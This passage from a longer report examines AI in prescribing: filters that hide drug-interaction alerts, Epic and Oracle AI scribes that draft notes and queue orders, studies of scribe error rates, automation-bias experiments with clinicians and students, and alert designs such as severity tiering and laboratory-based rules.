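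Although doctors ignored this warning 150 times, they heeded it 50 times, and hiding it would stop those corrections. The hospital would also lose the chance to get doctors to heed it more often by wording it more clearly. Once the alert is hidden, doctors can no longer respond to it, so retraining the filter on later data can't reveal that hiding it was a mistake.

Most of the interaction overrides in Nanji's outpatient study were wrong, and in Nairobi the experts disagreed with most of the clinicians' responses to red alerts. A filter trained on either group's decisions would learn the clinicians' mistakes along with their good judgement.

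Training the filter on harm to patients instead of overrides avoids that problem, but it can teach the filter to hide alerts that prevent harm. If doctors respond to the warfarin alert by ordering extra clotting tests, fewer patients bleed, and the alert looks unnecessary. Pharmacists' judgements of whether each alert was warranted would make better training data, although they are expensive to collect and research teams apply very different standards. A hospital can reduce the risk from wrongly hidden alerts by exempting its most dangerous drug pairs from the filter and by continuing to show doctors a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide.

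For some alerts, a hospital may need only a written threshold, such as the one Muylle and colleagues set for potassium alerts, rather than a learned filter. Any pharmacist can read and change such a threshold.

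## What goes wrong when AI drafts the plan and queues the orders?

A model that checks prescriptions, like the one in the Nairobi clinics, reviews a decision the clinician has already made. An AI scribe writes down the decision and may also queue the orders, so its mistakes can become part of the plan. Several research teams have measured errors in the notes that scribes draft, but very few have published anything on errors in the orders.

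### What Epic and Oracle offer

At least seven organizations were using Epic's scribe, Chart with Art (first called AI Charting), when the company released it in February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. Many more could follow, because Epic held more than 42% of the US acute care hospital market in 2024, according to figures from research firm Klas that Healthcare Dive reported.

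Oracle Health, a competing EHR company, added orders to its Clinical AI Agent in the same month. The orders the agent drafts include laboratory tests, imaging, follow-up appointments, and new and refilled prescriptions (Oracle, 2026). It fills in each order using the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favourites and the organization's preferences. Oracle calls the drafts "highly accurate", but its announcement gives no accuracy figure.

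Epic and Oracle both leave final approval to the clinician. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review draft notes and suggested orders before placing them. Oracle describes its drafts as "easy for physicians to review and approve". These statements describe intended use. Software can require a signature, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the draft.

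### How an error gets into the draft

Speech recognition can get a drug wrong before the language model starts drafting. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using Epic's scribe in the cardiology clinic of OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital. The scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and turned nebivolol, a beta-blocker, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor who reads the draft will probably notice these mistakes, but could more easily miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

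An AI scribe can use the patient's record to clarify vague speech. If someone mentions only a "diuretic", Epic's scribe can match the word to the furosemide 20 mg on the patient's medication list, but this helps only if the list is right.

Doctors and patients also leave many details unspoken. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists wore camera glasses while acting out interviews about patients' medicines. A scribe built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then processed 100 of the recordings twice, once with the video and once with sound alone.

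| Detail recorded correctly | Sound only | Sound and video |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drug name | 80% | 98% |
| Strength and form | 28% | 97% |
| Dosing directions | 91% | 99% |
| All details, including patient information | 81% | 98% |

Of the 410 errors the model made from sound alone, 358 were omissions. Many of the missing details were printed on the packets, which were visible in the video. The researchers had used video to refine their instructions to the model, so a scribe designed for sound might do better. Even with video, the model recorded one tablet of 145 mg as 160 mg, and changed a drug for use "when required" into one or two tablets every night.

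If the drug's strength is left blank, the doctor can at least see that something is missing. If the software fills in the strength from earlier orders, the order looks complete, and the doctor may not realize that nobody stated the strength during the visit.

An AI scribe can also transcribe every word correctly and still record the wrong decision. Suppose the woman on warfarin visits her doctor about the urinary infection. The doctor says she would normally prescribe Bactrim but, because of the warfarin, will use cephalexin instead. If the draft shortens this to "start Bactrim", it records the drug she rejected as the one she chose.

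Similar errors have occurred in real clinics. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which one draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another draft listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. At OLVG, a patient described a history of cancer, and the cardiologist's draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

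Suppose the doctor also tells the woman to stop taking ibuprofen for her knee, because it adds to warfarin's bleeding risk. If the scribe leaves this out, the draft contains no wrong sentence or order for the doctor to notice. An interaction check that runs only on new orders won't catch the omission either. In the Davis pilot, one draft wrongly stated that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the doctor gave that error the highest severity rating.

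### From the draft to the next visit

The scribe now queues Bactrim for the woman. If no interaction alert appears, the doctor has to catch the mistake by reading the order.

She has to correct both the order and the sentence in the note. If she deletes the order but leaves the sentence, the patient gets the right antibiotic but the record shows the wrong one. If she corrects the sentence but signs the order, the pharmacy receives a prescription for Bactrim. A product could prevent these errors by warning her when the signed note and the orders don't match.

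Once the doctor signs the note, other clinicians will reasonably take it as her account of the visit, and software will use it too. Epic's Insights feature summarizes a patient's chart before a visit. According to Epic, clinicians used it more than 16 million times a month by February 2026, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Its summaries can also include notes from other organizations. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports Epic's claim that 68% of surveyed users found information in such summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Oracle added a similar tool in August 2026 that summarizes a patient's history, laboratory results and medications, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*.

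The same connections that give doctors useful information can also spread a false statement. A year later, another doctor might read in a summary that the woman took Bactrim while on warfarin. Her record shows no bleeding afterwards, so the doctor could conclude that she tolerates the combination and prescribe it. Copied text can also preserve an old error, but a summary rewords it, making it harder to trace to the original note.

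Meijer and de Jong found that Epic's drafts improved when the scribe could use more of the chart. But if the chart contains a mistake from an earlier scribe note, the next draft may repeat it, and the two notes will appear to confirm each other. The announcements from Epic and Oracle give no figures on how often this happens.

### How many notes contain errors

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's. The residents then checked the 44 resulting drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%), an average of 2.9 per draft across all 44.

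Omissions made up 88 of the 127 errors. Biro's team points out that these may be the hardest to find, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. A doctor who reviews notes after seeing several more patients may no longer remember. Omissions were 83% of the errors for one of the two products and 54% for the other, which more often included irrelevant or misplaced text. A hospital that changes supplier may therefore need to teach its doctors to look for different mistakes.

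The 70% includes trivial errors, and 11 scripts are a small sample. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six scribes for primary care, also found omissions in every product's output, but no errors in names or numbers.

In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe to create 7,545 notes from real visits during July and August 2024, and they rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real but misattributed or wrongly included information in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. 68% of the drafts received a perfect score.

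Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between these results and Biro's. The residents in Biro's study were looking for every error, while the Davis physicians filled in a survey that typically took 38 seconds. The Davis physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and whatever could make them miss an omission in ordinary work could also make them miss it in the survey.

The Davis pilot also measured editing, and physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with usable data (14.9%) unchanged. They may have read these notes and found nothing to fix. But if they were equally likely to leave a note unchanged whether or not it contained a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The pilot did not check the signed notes, so it can't show how accurate this estimate is.

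University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarizes a study by Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration. In the study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in every case. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

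These scores measure thoroughness, organization and other qualities besides accuracy, so a note with a low score may not have contained a dangerous mistake. The recordings were also difficult. Two included non-English accents, one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks. The clinicians wrote their notes without the usual interruptions of a real clinic. But a scribe has to work in noisy rooms too, and the gap was wider in the visits with noise and masks.

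The Veterans study, like Biro's, tested drafts before any doctor had edited them. Taylor Anderson, who led a separate test of five scribes, told The Hospitalist that no current research examined the edited note that enters the chart. Her own test, also of unedited drafts, found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, a much worse result than the Davis pilot's.

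Comments from doctors using an AI scribe in everyday practice suggest that medication errors trouble them most. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 visits at a large US health system where 470 physicians used a scribe from the company Abridge. Only 55 of the physicians left written comments, 467 in all. The researchers removed 77 comments that did not concern safety. Of the remaining 390, 72 (18.5%) were about medication errors, the largest group. These errors included wrong doses, invented details and unclear instructions for gradually changing a dose, but also misspelled drug names.

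Dividing 72 by 50,123 gives 0.14%, which is not a meaningful error rate because most physicians never commented, and a doctor who corrects a dose may not report it. The 18.5% doesn't measure how often scribes get medicines wrong either, because one physician alone left 151 comments. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, which is all the data can support. In a separate survey of users of several scribes, some physicians reported invented medication recommendations, while others thought the scribe prevented the mistakes they made when typing and listening at once.

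### How little is known about orders

An error rate for notes can't be used to estimate the error rate for orders. Even when a note is correct, the software can queue the wrong tablet if it matches the drug to the wrong entry in the EHR's list, and some errors in notes, such as an omitted family history, may not affect any order. An order also reaches the patient sooner, because the pharmacy can act on it the same day.

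Microsoft researchers ran what they describe as the first competition in extracting orders from doctor-patient conversations. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) reports that six teams tested models on 100 consultations from two research collections. Medically trained annotators had identified 255 orders for medicines, tests, imaging and follow-up visits.

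The winning team gave GPT-4 detailed instructions and reached an F1 score of 81.8%. F1 combines the share of real orders the model found with the share of its proposed orders that were real. If a system proposed 255 orders, the same as the number of real orders, a score of 81.8% would mean roughly 209 matches, 46 missed orders and 46 orders that nobody had placed. GPT-4o, a similar model, scored only 63.6% with a simple instruction, so two products built on similar models could perform very differently.

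The researchers scored each order's description by how many words it shared with the annotators' version, and the winner averaged 66.8%. This measure is poorly suited to judging safety. If the doctor ordered "lasix 40 milligrams a day" and the model wrote "lasix 80 milligrams a day", four of the five words would match and the description would score 80%, despite the doubled dose. A correct order worded differently could score much lower.

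A scribe also has to distinguish mentioning a drug from ordering it. In one of the task's consultations, the doctor said to continue omeprazole, a stomach drug the patient already took. The correct answer was to create no order, since the doctor had not renewed the prescription. A scribe that created an order could leave the patient with two prescriptions for the same drug.

A hospital can't use these results to estimate how often Epic's or Oracle's product queues a wrong order, because the teams used research set-ups without the patient's chart, and newer models may do better. A useful study would compare each order a product queues with a recording of the visit, and then with the order the doctor signs. It would report wrong drugs, wrong doses, missing orders and invented orders separately, each with the number of orders checked.

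AI scribes may also affect treatment without queuing a wrong order. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* found that notes from AI-scribed visits recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but the odds that the doctor made a referral or new diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe during the same period. The study was retrospective, so differences between the doctors or patients could explain the result, and the study can't show whether the patients needed more treatment.

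### What doctors gain

The companies report large time savings. According to Miller, early users of Epic's scribe spent about 26% less time on documentation after hours. TechTarget reports that one clinic group cited Epic data suggesting savings of up to 60 minutes a day. Oracle (2025) claims that daily documentation time fell by nearly 30%. In their first evaluation at OLVG, Meijer and de Jong also found that documentation time per visit fell by about 30%, although doctors sometimes had to wait between patients for the draft.

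Larger independent studies report less impressive results. In JAMA, Rotenstein and colleagues linked scribes at several health systems to a modest drop in documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. Patel's newsletter AI-Rx puts the saving at 13 minutes of EHR time a day, or 3%, in a study of more than 8,500 clinicians. *Beyond Time Saved* describes a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, but the results varied considerably and the studies were generally of low quality.

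Besides saving time, AI drafting freed Meijer and de Jong from typing, and they immediately noticed more eye contact and better listening. A doctor who listens better may make fewer mistakes of her own. But Meijer and de Jong found it unsafe to skim the drafts as they would a junior doctor's note, and now advise reading every line.

For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, saving 13 minutes works out to 39 seconds per visit. If she spent 40 seconds longer checking each draft than the doctors in the JAMA study did, she would save no time.

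## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice from software?

A doctor may sign a wrong draft for lack of time, but people also accept wrong advice from software when they have all the time they need and a drug reference one click away. This tendency is called automation bias, and most of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms.

Relying on software is often sensible. If alerts catch nearly every dangerous order, a doctor who depends on them will usually do better than one who depends on memory. A doctor who misses a danger that the software also missed might have missed it without the software too. To find out whether the software contributed to such errors, researchers have to compare doctors who used it with doctors who did the same task without it.

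### Effort, workload and trust in advice

The most common explanation is that people are "cognitive misers" who prefer quick, adequate ways of thinking to slow, accurate ones. Relying on an alert system is one of the quick ways. A doctor who sees no alert may not look the drug up, or may open the right page but fail to take in the warning, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

Another explanation is workload. According to Lyell and colleagues, the prevailing view in research on people and machines was that automation bias occurs only when someone is doing several tasks at once. But some experiments have also found it in people doing a single task, so workload can't be the whole cause.

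Automation bias may also have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice but were led to believe it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A junior doctor who accepts a wrong dose from the software might also have accepted it from a consultant.

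### An experiment with 120 medical students

Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 medical students in Australia who were in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every case listed three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

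In three cases, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, it gave a correct alert for the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. The students had no time limit, and the researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference.

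| Alerts | Cases with an omission error (dangerous medicine prescribed) | Cases with a commission error (safe medicine left out) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students missed about 49% of the dangers. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%, and those errors came from students who overrode the alert. With incorrect alerts, the students missed 77.8%, so the faulty software added about 29 missed dangers per 100 cases. False alerts had an even larger effect, raising commission errors from about 7 to 64 per 100 cases.

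The reasons students typed when they overrode an alert suggest that many could not tell a correct alert from a false one. Some who overrode a correct alert wrote "vomiting" or "patient usual dose", which explains why the patient takes the drug but not why it is safe. Those who overrode a false alert often cited the drug reference, but some gave similarly irrelevant reasons.

Lyell and colleagues also tested whether harder work made the bias worse by lengthening some cases and interrupting others with a dose calculation. Neither change made a difference. When the alerts were incorrect, students missed the danger in 79.2% of the short cases, 79.3% of the short cases with an interruption and 75.0% of the long cases.

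This is only weak evidence against the workload explanation. Even without alerts, students missed about as many dangers in the long cases (48.3%) as in the short ones (45.8%), so the long cases may not have been much harder. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still on the screen to remind students where they had stopped, whereas a doctor who returns from an emergency to a different computer has no such reminder.

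### How many misses would cancel out the benefit?

The totals allow a rough estimate of how many dangers an alert system can miss before it does more harm than good. Suppose it misses a share *m* of dangerous orders. If clinicians behaved like the students, 77.8% of the missed orders and 8.3% of the flagged ones would go ahead. The overall share of dangerous orders that go ahead is then:

8.3% × (1 − *m*) + 77.8% × *m*

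This equals the 49.1% without alerts when *m* = (49.1 − 8.3) ÷ (77.8 − 8.3), or about 0.59. Counting only omission errors, alerts are therefore better than no alerts as long as they miss fewer than about 59% of dangerous orders.

The US hospital systems that McEvoy and colleagues tested did better than that, missing 31% of high-priority drug pairs. For 100 dangerous orders, the students' error rates would give these results:

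| Dangerous orders that go ahead | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Of the 69 that the software flags | 34 | 6 |
| Of the 31 that it misses | 15 | 24 |
| Of all 100 | 49 | 30 |

The alerts prevent 19 errors overall. But among patients whose danger the software misses, 24 receive the dangerous drug, compared with 15 if the hospital had no alerts. A hospital that compares only the totals would not notice these nine extra errors.

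The 59% break-even point is a poor standard for a real hospital, partly because the participants were students, and only 5.8% of them had any training in electronic prescribing. An experienced doctor would probably miss fewer dangers without alerts, so the alerts would be less valuable. If she missed 30% on her own and the other two rates stayed the same, the break-even point would fall to 31%. The prescribing was also simulated, so mistakes harmed nobody.

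Every missed danger in the study came with a false alert in the same case, so it is also unclear whether a miss alone would mislead people more or less. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have assumed that she had found the case's only problem.

The calculation also assumes that people trust the software equally no matter how often it fails. Doctors who noticed that it missed half of all dangers would probably start checking for themselves. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor highly accurate automation less closely, so they are less likely to notice when it fails. Finally, the calculation leaves out commission errors. Including them would make alerts with many false alarms look worse.

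### What the students looked up

The simulated system recorded when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed these records for the cases without interruptions.

| Alerts | Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | Errors among those who opened it | Errors among those who did not |
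|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Incorrect | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the alerts were incorrect, students looked up the dangerous medicine about a third as often as they did without alerts. Those who looked it up still prescribed it in almost half of the cases, although a pharmacist had confirmed that the reference contained enough information to identify the danger. When a false alert warned against a safe medicine, 45.9% of the students who opened the medicine's reference page still did not prescribe it, although the page contradicted the alert.

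Opening the reference less often seems to explain only about two-fifths of the extra errors. Students with incorrect alerts missed 77% of the dangers, compared with 47% for students without alerts. If the students with incorrect alerts had opened the reference as often as the others, and the error rates in the last row had stayed the same, they would have missed about 65%. By this estimate, the rest of the increase comes from students doing worse whether or not they opened the reference. The estimate is rough, because students who open a reference may also be more careful in other ways.

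Students also spent a smaller share of their task time reading when they had alerts. Among those who opened at least one page, the share was 34% without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Some of this drop is a benefit of correct alerts, since a student who gets a correct warning has less to look up.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* also refers to a separate analysis of mental effort in the same experiment, which found that students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not. They were apparently putting in less effort rather than being overwhelmed, which fits the cognitive miser view. However, the students had no deadline and no other patients waiting, so the experiment can't rule out overload as a cause in a busy emergency department.

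### Wrong advice from language models

A rule-based alert is usually a line or two of text, but a language model can give a wrong answer along with a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial of how this affects doctors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

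Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original, error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Physicians who received error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three altered ones, the gap in those three was about 28 points.

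The physicians' training did not prevent this, but it may have helped. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show whether the physicians did worse with flawed suggestions than they would have with none, and we can't do a break-even calculation like the one for the students. Diagnosing a written case also differs from treating a patient who can answer questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from such cases or similarly structured tasks.

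*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 preprint on a trial that tested real discharge documents in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their documents either prepared from a standard template or drafted by a language model and reviewed by a doctor. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had documents drafted by the model.

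Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

A doctor who has just seen the child is probably more likely to notice an invented symptom or test result, which she won't remember, than a wrong expansion of her own shorthand, which may read perfectly well. For example, "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and emergency departments use both drugs. To catch the mistake, she has to recall which one she meant, because the sentence may make sense with either.

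The reviewers judged none of the errors in the doctors' final records to be serious, but with only 58 drafts, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 5%. The study also shows that editing is poor evidence of careful checking, because doctors changed most of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place.

### A trial that found no sign of copying

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in a much larger trial and did not find it. The trial included 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of them talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. PreA asked about their symptoms and gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist's report contained only age and sex.

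Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a report from PreA, a chatbot that patients used before their consultations. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. With so little time, specialists might well have copied the chatbot's conclusions.

If the specialists had simply adopted what the model wrote, their notes on PreA's patients should have looked different from their other notes. Tao and colleagues tested whether a statistical classifier could tell the two groups of notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the sections on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the model's text.

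The evidence is weaker than that. PreA's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of the cases examined. They rarely disagreed, and in the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare. When a model is usually right, a doctor who copies it will often write the same note as one who thinks independently. Their notes differ only when the model is wrong, and the comparison did not look at those patients separately.

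If PreA gave a wrong diagnosis to 3% of the 1,380 patients who used it, and specialists accepted half of those diagnoses, about 20 notes would be wrong, probably too few for the classifier to detect. The specialists' answers also suggest that PreA influenced them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found it useful in their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features.

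The trial gives some evidence against wholesale copying. The specialists also had an advantage over the physicians in Pakistan, because the patient was in the room and could correct a mistake in the report.

### Do experience and explanations help?

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists got 79.7% of the ratings right and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

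Experience therefore mattered mainly when the advice was wrong. A hospital whose radiologists use accurate software might conclude that beginners do as well as experts, and discover the difference only when the software fails. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than a product in clinical use would have.

Professionals can also overlook problems that the software fails to flag. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, but the result matches the students' omission errors.

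In ordinary practice, clinicians catch many errors but not all. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills that protect experienced clinicians. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. But the study compared two three-month periods without randomization, so a change in the patients could explain the fall.

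Explanations meant to help doctors judge a software recommendation can be unreliable. With many AI systems, separate software produces the explanation after the prediction and only approximates how the model reached it. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice, although he rates the evidence for this as limited.

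An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem again. If an alert lists the patient's potassium from yesterday as 5.8 mmol/L, the doctor can confirm it in seconds. But to check a language model's well-written paragraph in favor of a particular antibiotic, she has to weigh the infection, the allergies and the other medicines herself.

Sánchez similarly suggests that AI has helped doctors more with images than with diagnosis because its advice about images is easier to check. In mammography, the software marks a spot and the radiologist looks at it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians diagnosing complex written cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by accepting more of its advice, but they had no easy way to know when it was right. No study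 has tested this explanation directly.

### Ignoring alerts and trusting them

Doctors override 80% to 90% of interaction alerts on average, but the students followed most of the false ones. Part of the difference comes from what each group expected of the alerts. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate and showed them only a few, while hospital doctors have seen hundreds of false alarms.

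If doctors responded to alerts as the students did, they would leave out a safe drug after about 64 of the 99 false alerts in the earlier example of 1,000 orders. Without alerts, they would leave out a safe drug in about 7 of those cases. The alerts would stop only three or four dangerous orders. Doctors who override most alerts avoid these omissions, but they also miss some correct warnings.

How much work each response takes probably matters too. In the experiment, students had to type a reason to override the alert, but could remove a drug without giving a reason or finding a replacement. In practice, a doctor who removes Bactrim because the patient takes warfarin still has an infection to treat, so overriding the alert is usually quicker.

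The same reasoning could explain why clinicians reject advice from some language models and accept it from others. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts, although experts judged most of the advice sound. Following an alert meant changing a plan they had already made. The physicians in Pakistan could use the model's suggestions to reach a diagnosis, so accepting one saved them work. Accepting a pre-filled order set also saves a doctor work.

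Doctors can also distrust alerts and still assume that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, practising prescribers reported that excessive alerts disrupted their work and that they could come to rely too much on the system.

Reducing false alarms may therefore give doctors more reason to read the remaining alerts, but also more reason to be less careful when none appears. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI that checks prescriptions, warns that when software hides alerts it classifies as low-risk, staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that the order is correct.

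## What makes a clinician's review catch errors?

A hospital can redesign the ordering screen to help doctors notice mistakes, and it can have a second person check orders. Randomized trials have tested shorter alert lists, alerts that use laboratory results, alerts that interrupt, and hard stops. The evidence for sorting alerts by severity and unticking risky boxes comes mainly from weaker comparisons. The case for required fields, second confirmations and showing the source of a drafted order is based largely on judgment.

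### Fewer alerts, sorted by severity

Removing low-value alerts should leave doctors more attention for the rest. In the Dutch trial by Bakker and colleagues, nine intensive care units showed doctors only alerts for interactions that were high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

Doctors still override most medication alerts after a hospital turns some of them off. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, describes a hospital that stopped showing alerts for interactions of intermediate severity, after which acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

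Tiering keeps the alerts but displays them differently by severity. The most severe might block the order, the next group might interrupt, and the mildest might appear as a line of text. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared hospital prescribing with and without tiers. Clinicians accepted 34% of the most severe alerts without tiers and 100% with them, but only because the tiered system made those alerts hard stops. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative because clinicians could still override them. They accepted 10% of these alerts without tiers and 29% with them.

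Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston lost most of this distinction when it moved its clinics to a commercial EHR in 2015. Acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Showing about six times as many interruptive alerts was probably not the main cause, because switching off the lowest tier later halved the number but raised acceptance of the most severe alerts only from 9.1% to 12.7%. The old system had shown each alert as soon as the doctor chose the drug, while the new one showed them together when she signed and let her dismiss them all with one click.

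A higher tier doesn't guarantee more attention. In *Can an electronic prescribing system detect doctors …?* (2011), the typical doctor heeded 34% of low-level alerts but only 23% of intermediate ones. Alerts in the lowest tier can have almost no effect. At the Chinese hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The tiers covered different kinds of problem, so how the alerts were displayed can't explain the whole difference, but a hospital that moves an alert to the reminder tier should expect doctors to ignore it.

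### Laboratory results and doses

Experts who review a patient's medicines rely heavily on details that simple alerts don't use. In *Identification of Medication Prescription Errors and Factors of Clinical Relevance*, two software systems produced an average of 15.5 alerts per patient for 314 Swiss hospital patients, while clinical pharmacologists recommended an average of only 0.8 changes per patient. Details such as laboratory results and other illnesses were decisive in about 70% of the pharmacologists' judgments about which alerts mattered.

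Rules that use these details can greatly reduce false alarms, as the potassium and statin examples showed, but it has been harder to show that they make doctors prescribe more safely. The *Modulators* review includes a randomized trial that added the patient's latest potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) to alerts about drugs that raise potassium. For high-risk patients, doctors followed 15.3% of the alerts with the results and 16.8% of those without, a difference that chance could explain. For other patients, doctors followed fewer alerts when they could see the results. Seeing the results seems to have helped doctors dismiss alerts, but not recognize which ones they should follow.

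Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues (2019), in *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, tested a more elaborate design in a year-long trial covering more than 34,000 hospital stays. The software reminded doctors when nobody had measured or ordered a potassium level, warned them when the level was rising, and removed the notice once it no longer applied. With the software, 4.7% of the intervals between potassium tests exceeded 72 hours, compared with 4.1% without it, and high potassium was no less common. Staff in both groups tested potassium about once a day on average, which left little for the software to improve.

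*Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* (Muylle and colleagues) reports that alert acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5% after a redesign, but the redesign also changed what counted as acceptance. Before it, a doctor accepted an alert by not prescribing the combination. Afterwards, ordering a potassium test was enough for middle-tier alerts. The odds ratio for high potassium was 1.09, with an interval from 0.17 to 6.92, so the study can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The best-supported reason to use laboratory results in alerts is that doctors see fewer alerts.

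A dose check is simpler because it can compare the total dose with a limit. It has to use the total, not the number entered, or it would miss an error like the San Francisco overdose.

### Alerts that interrupt

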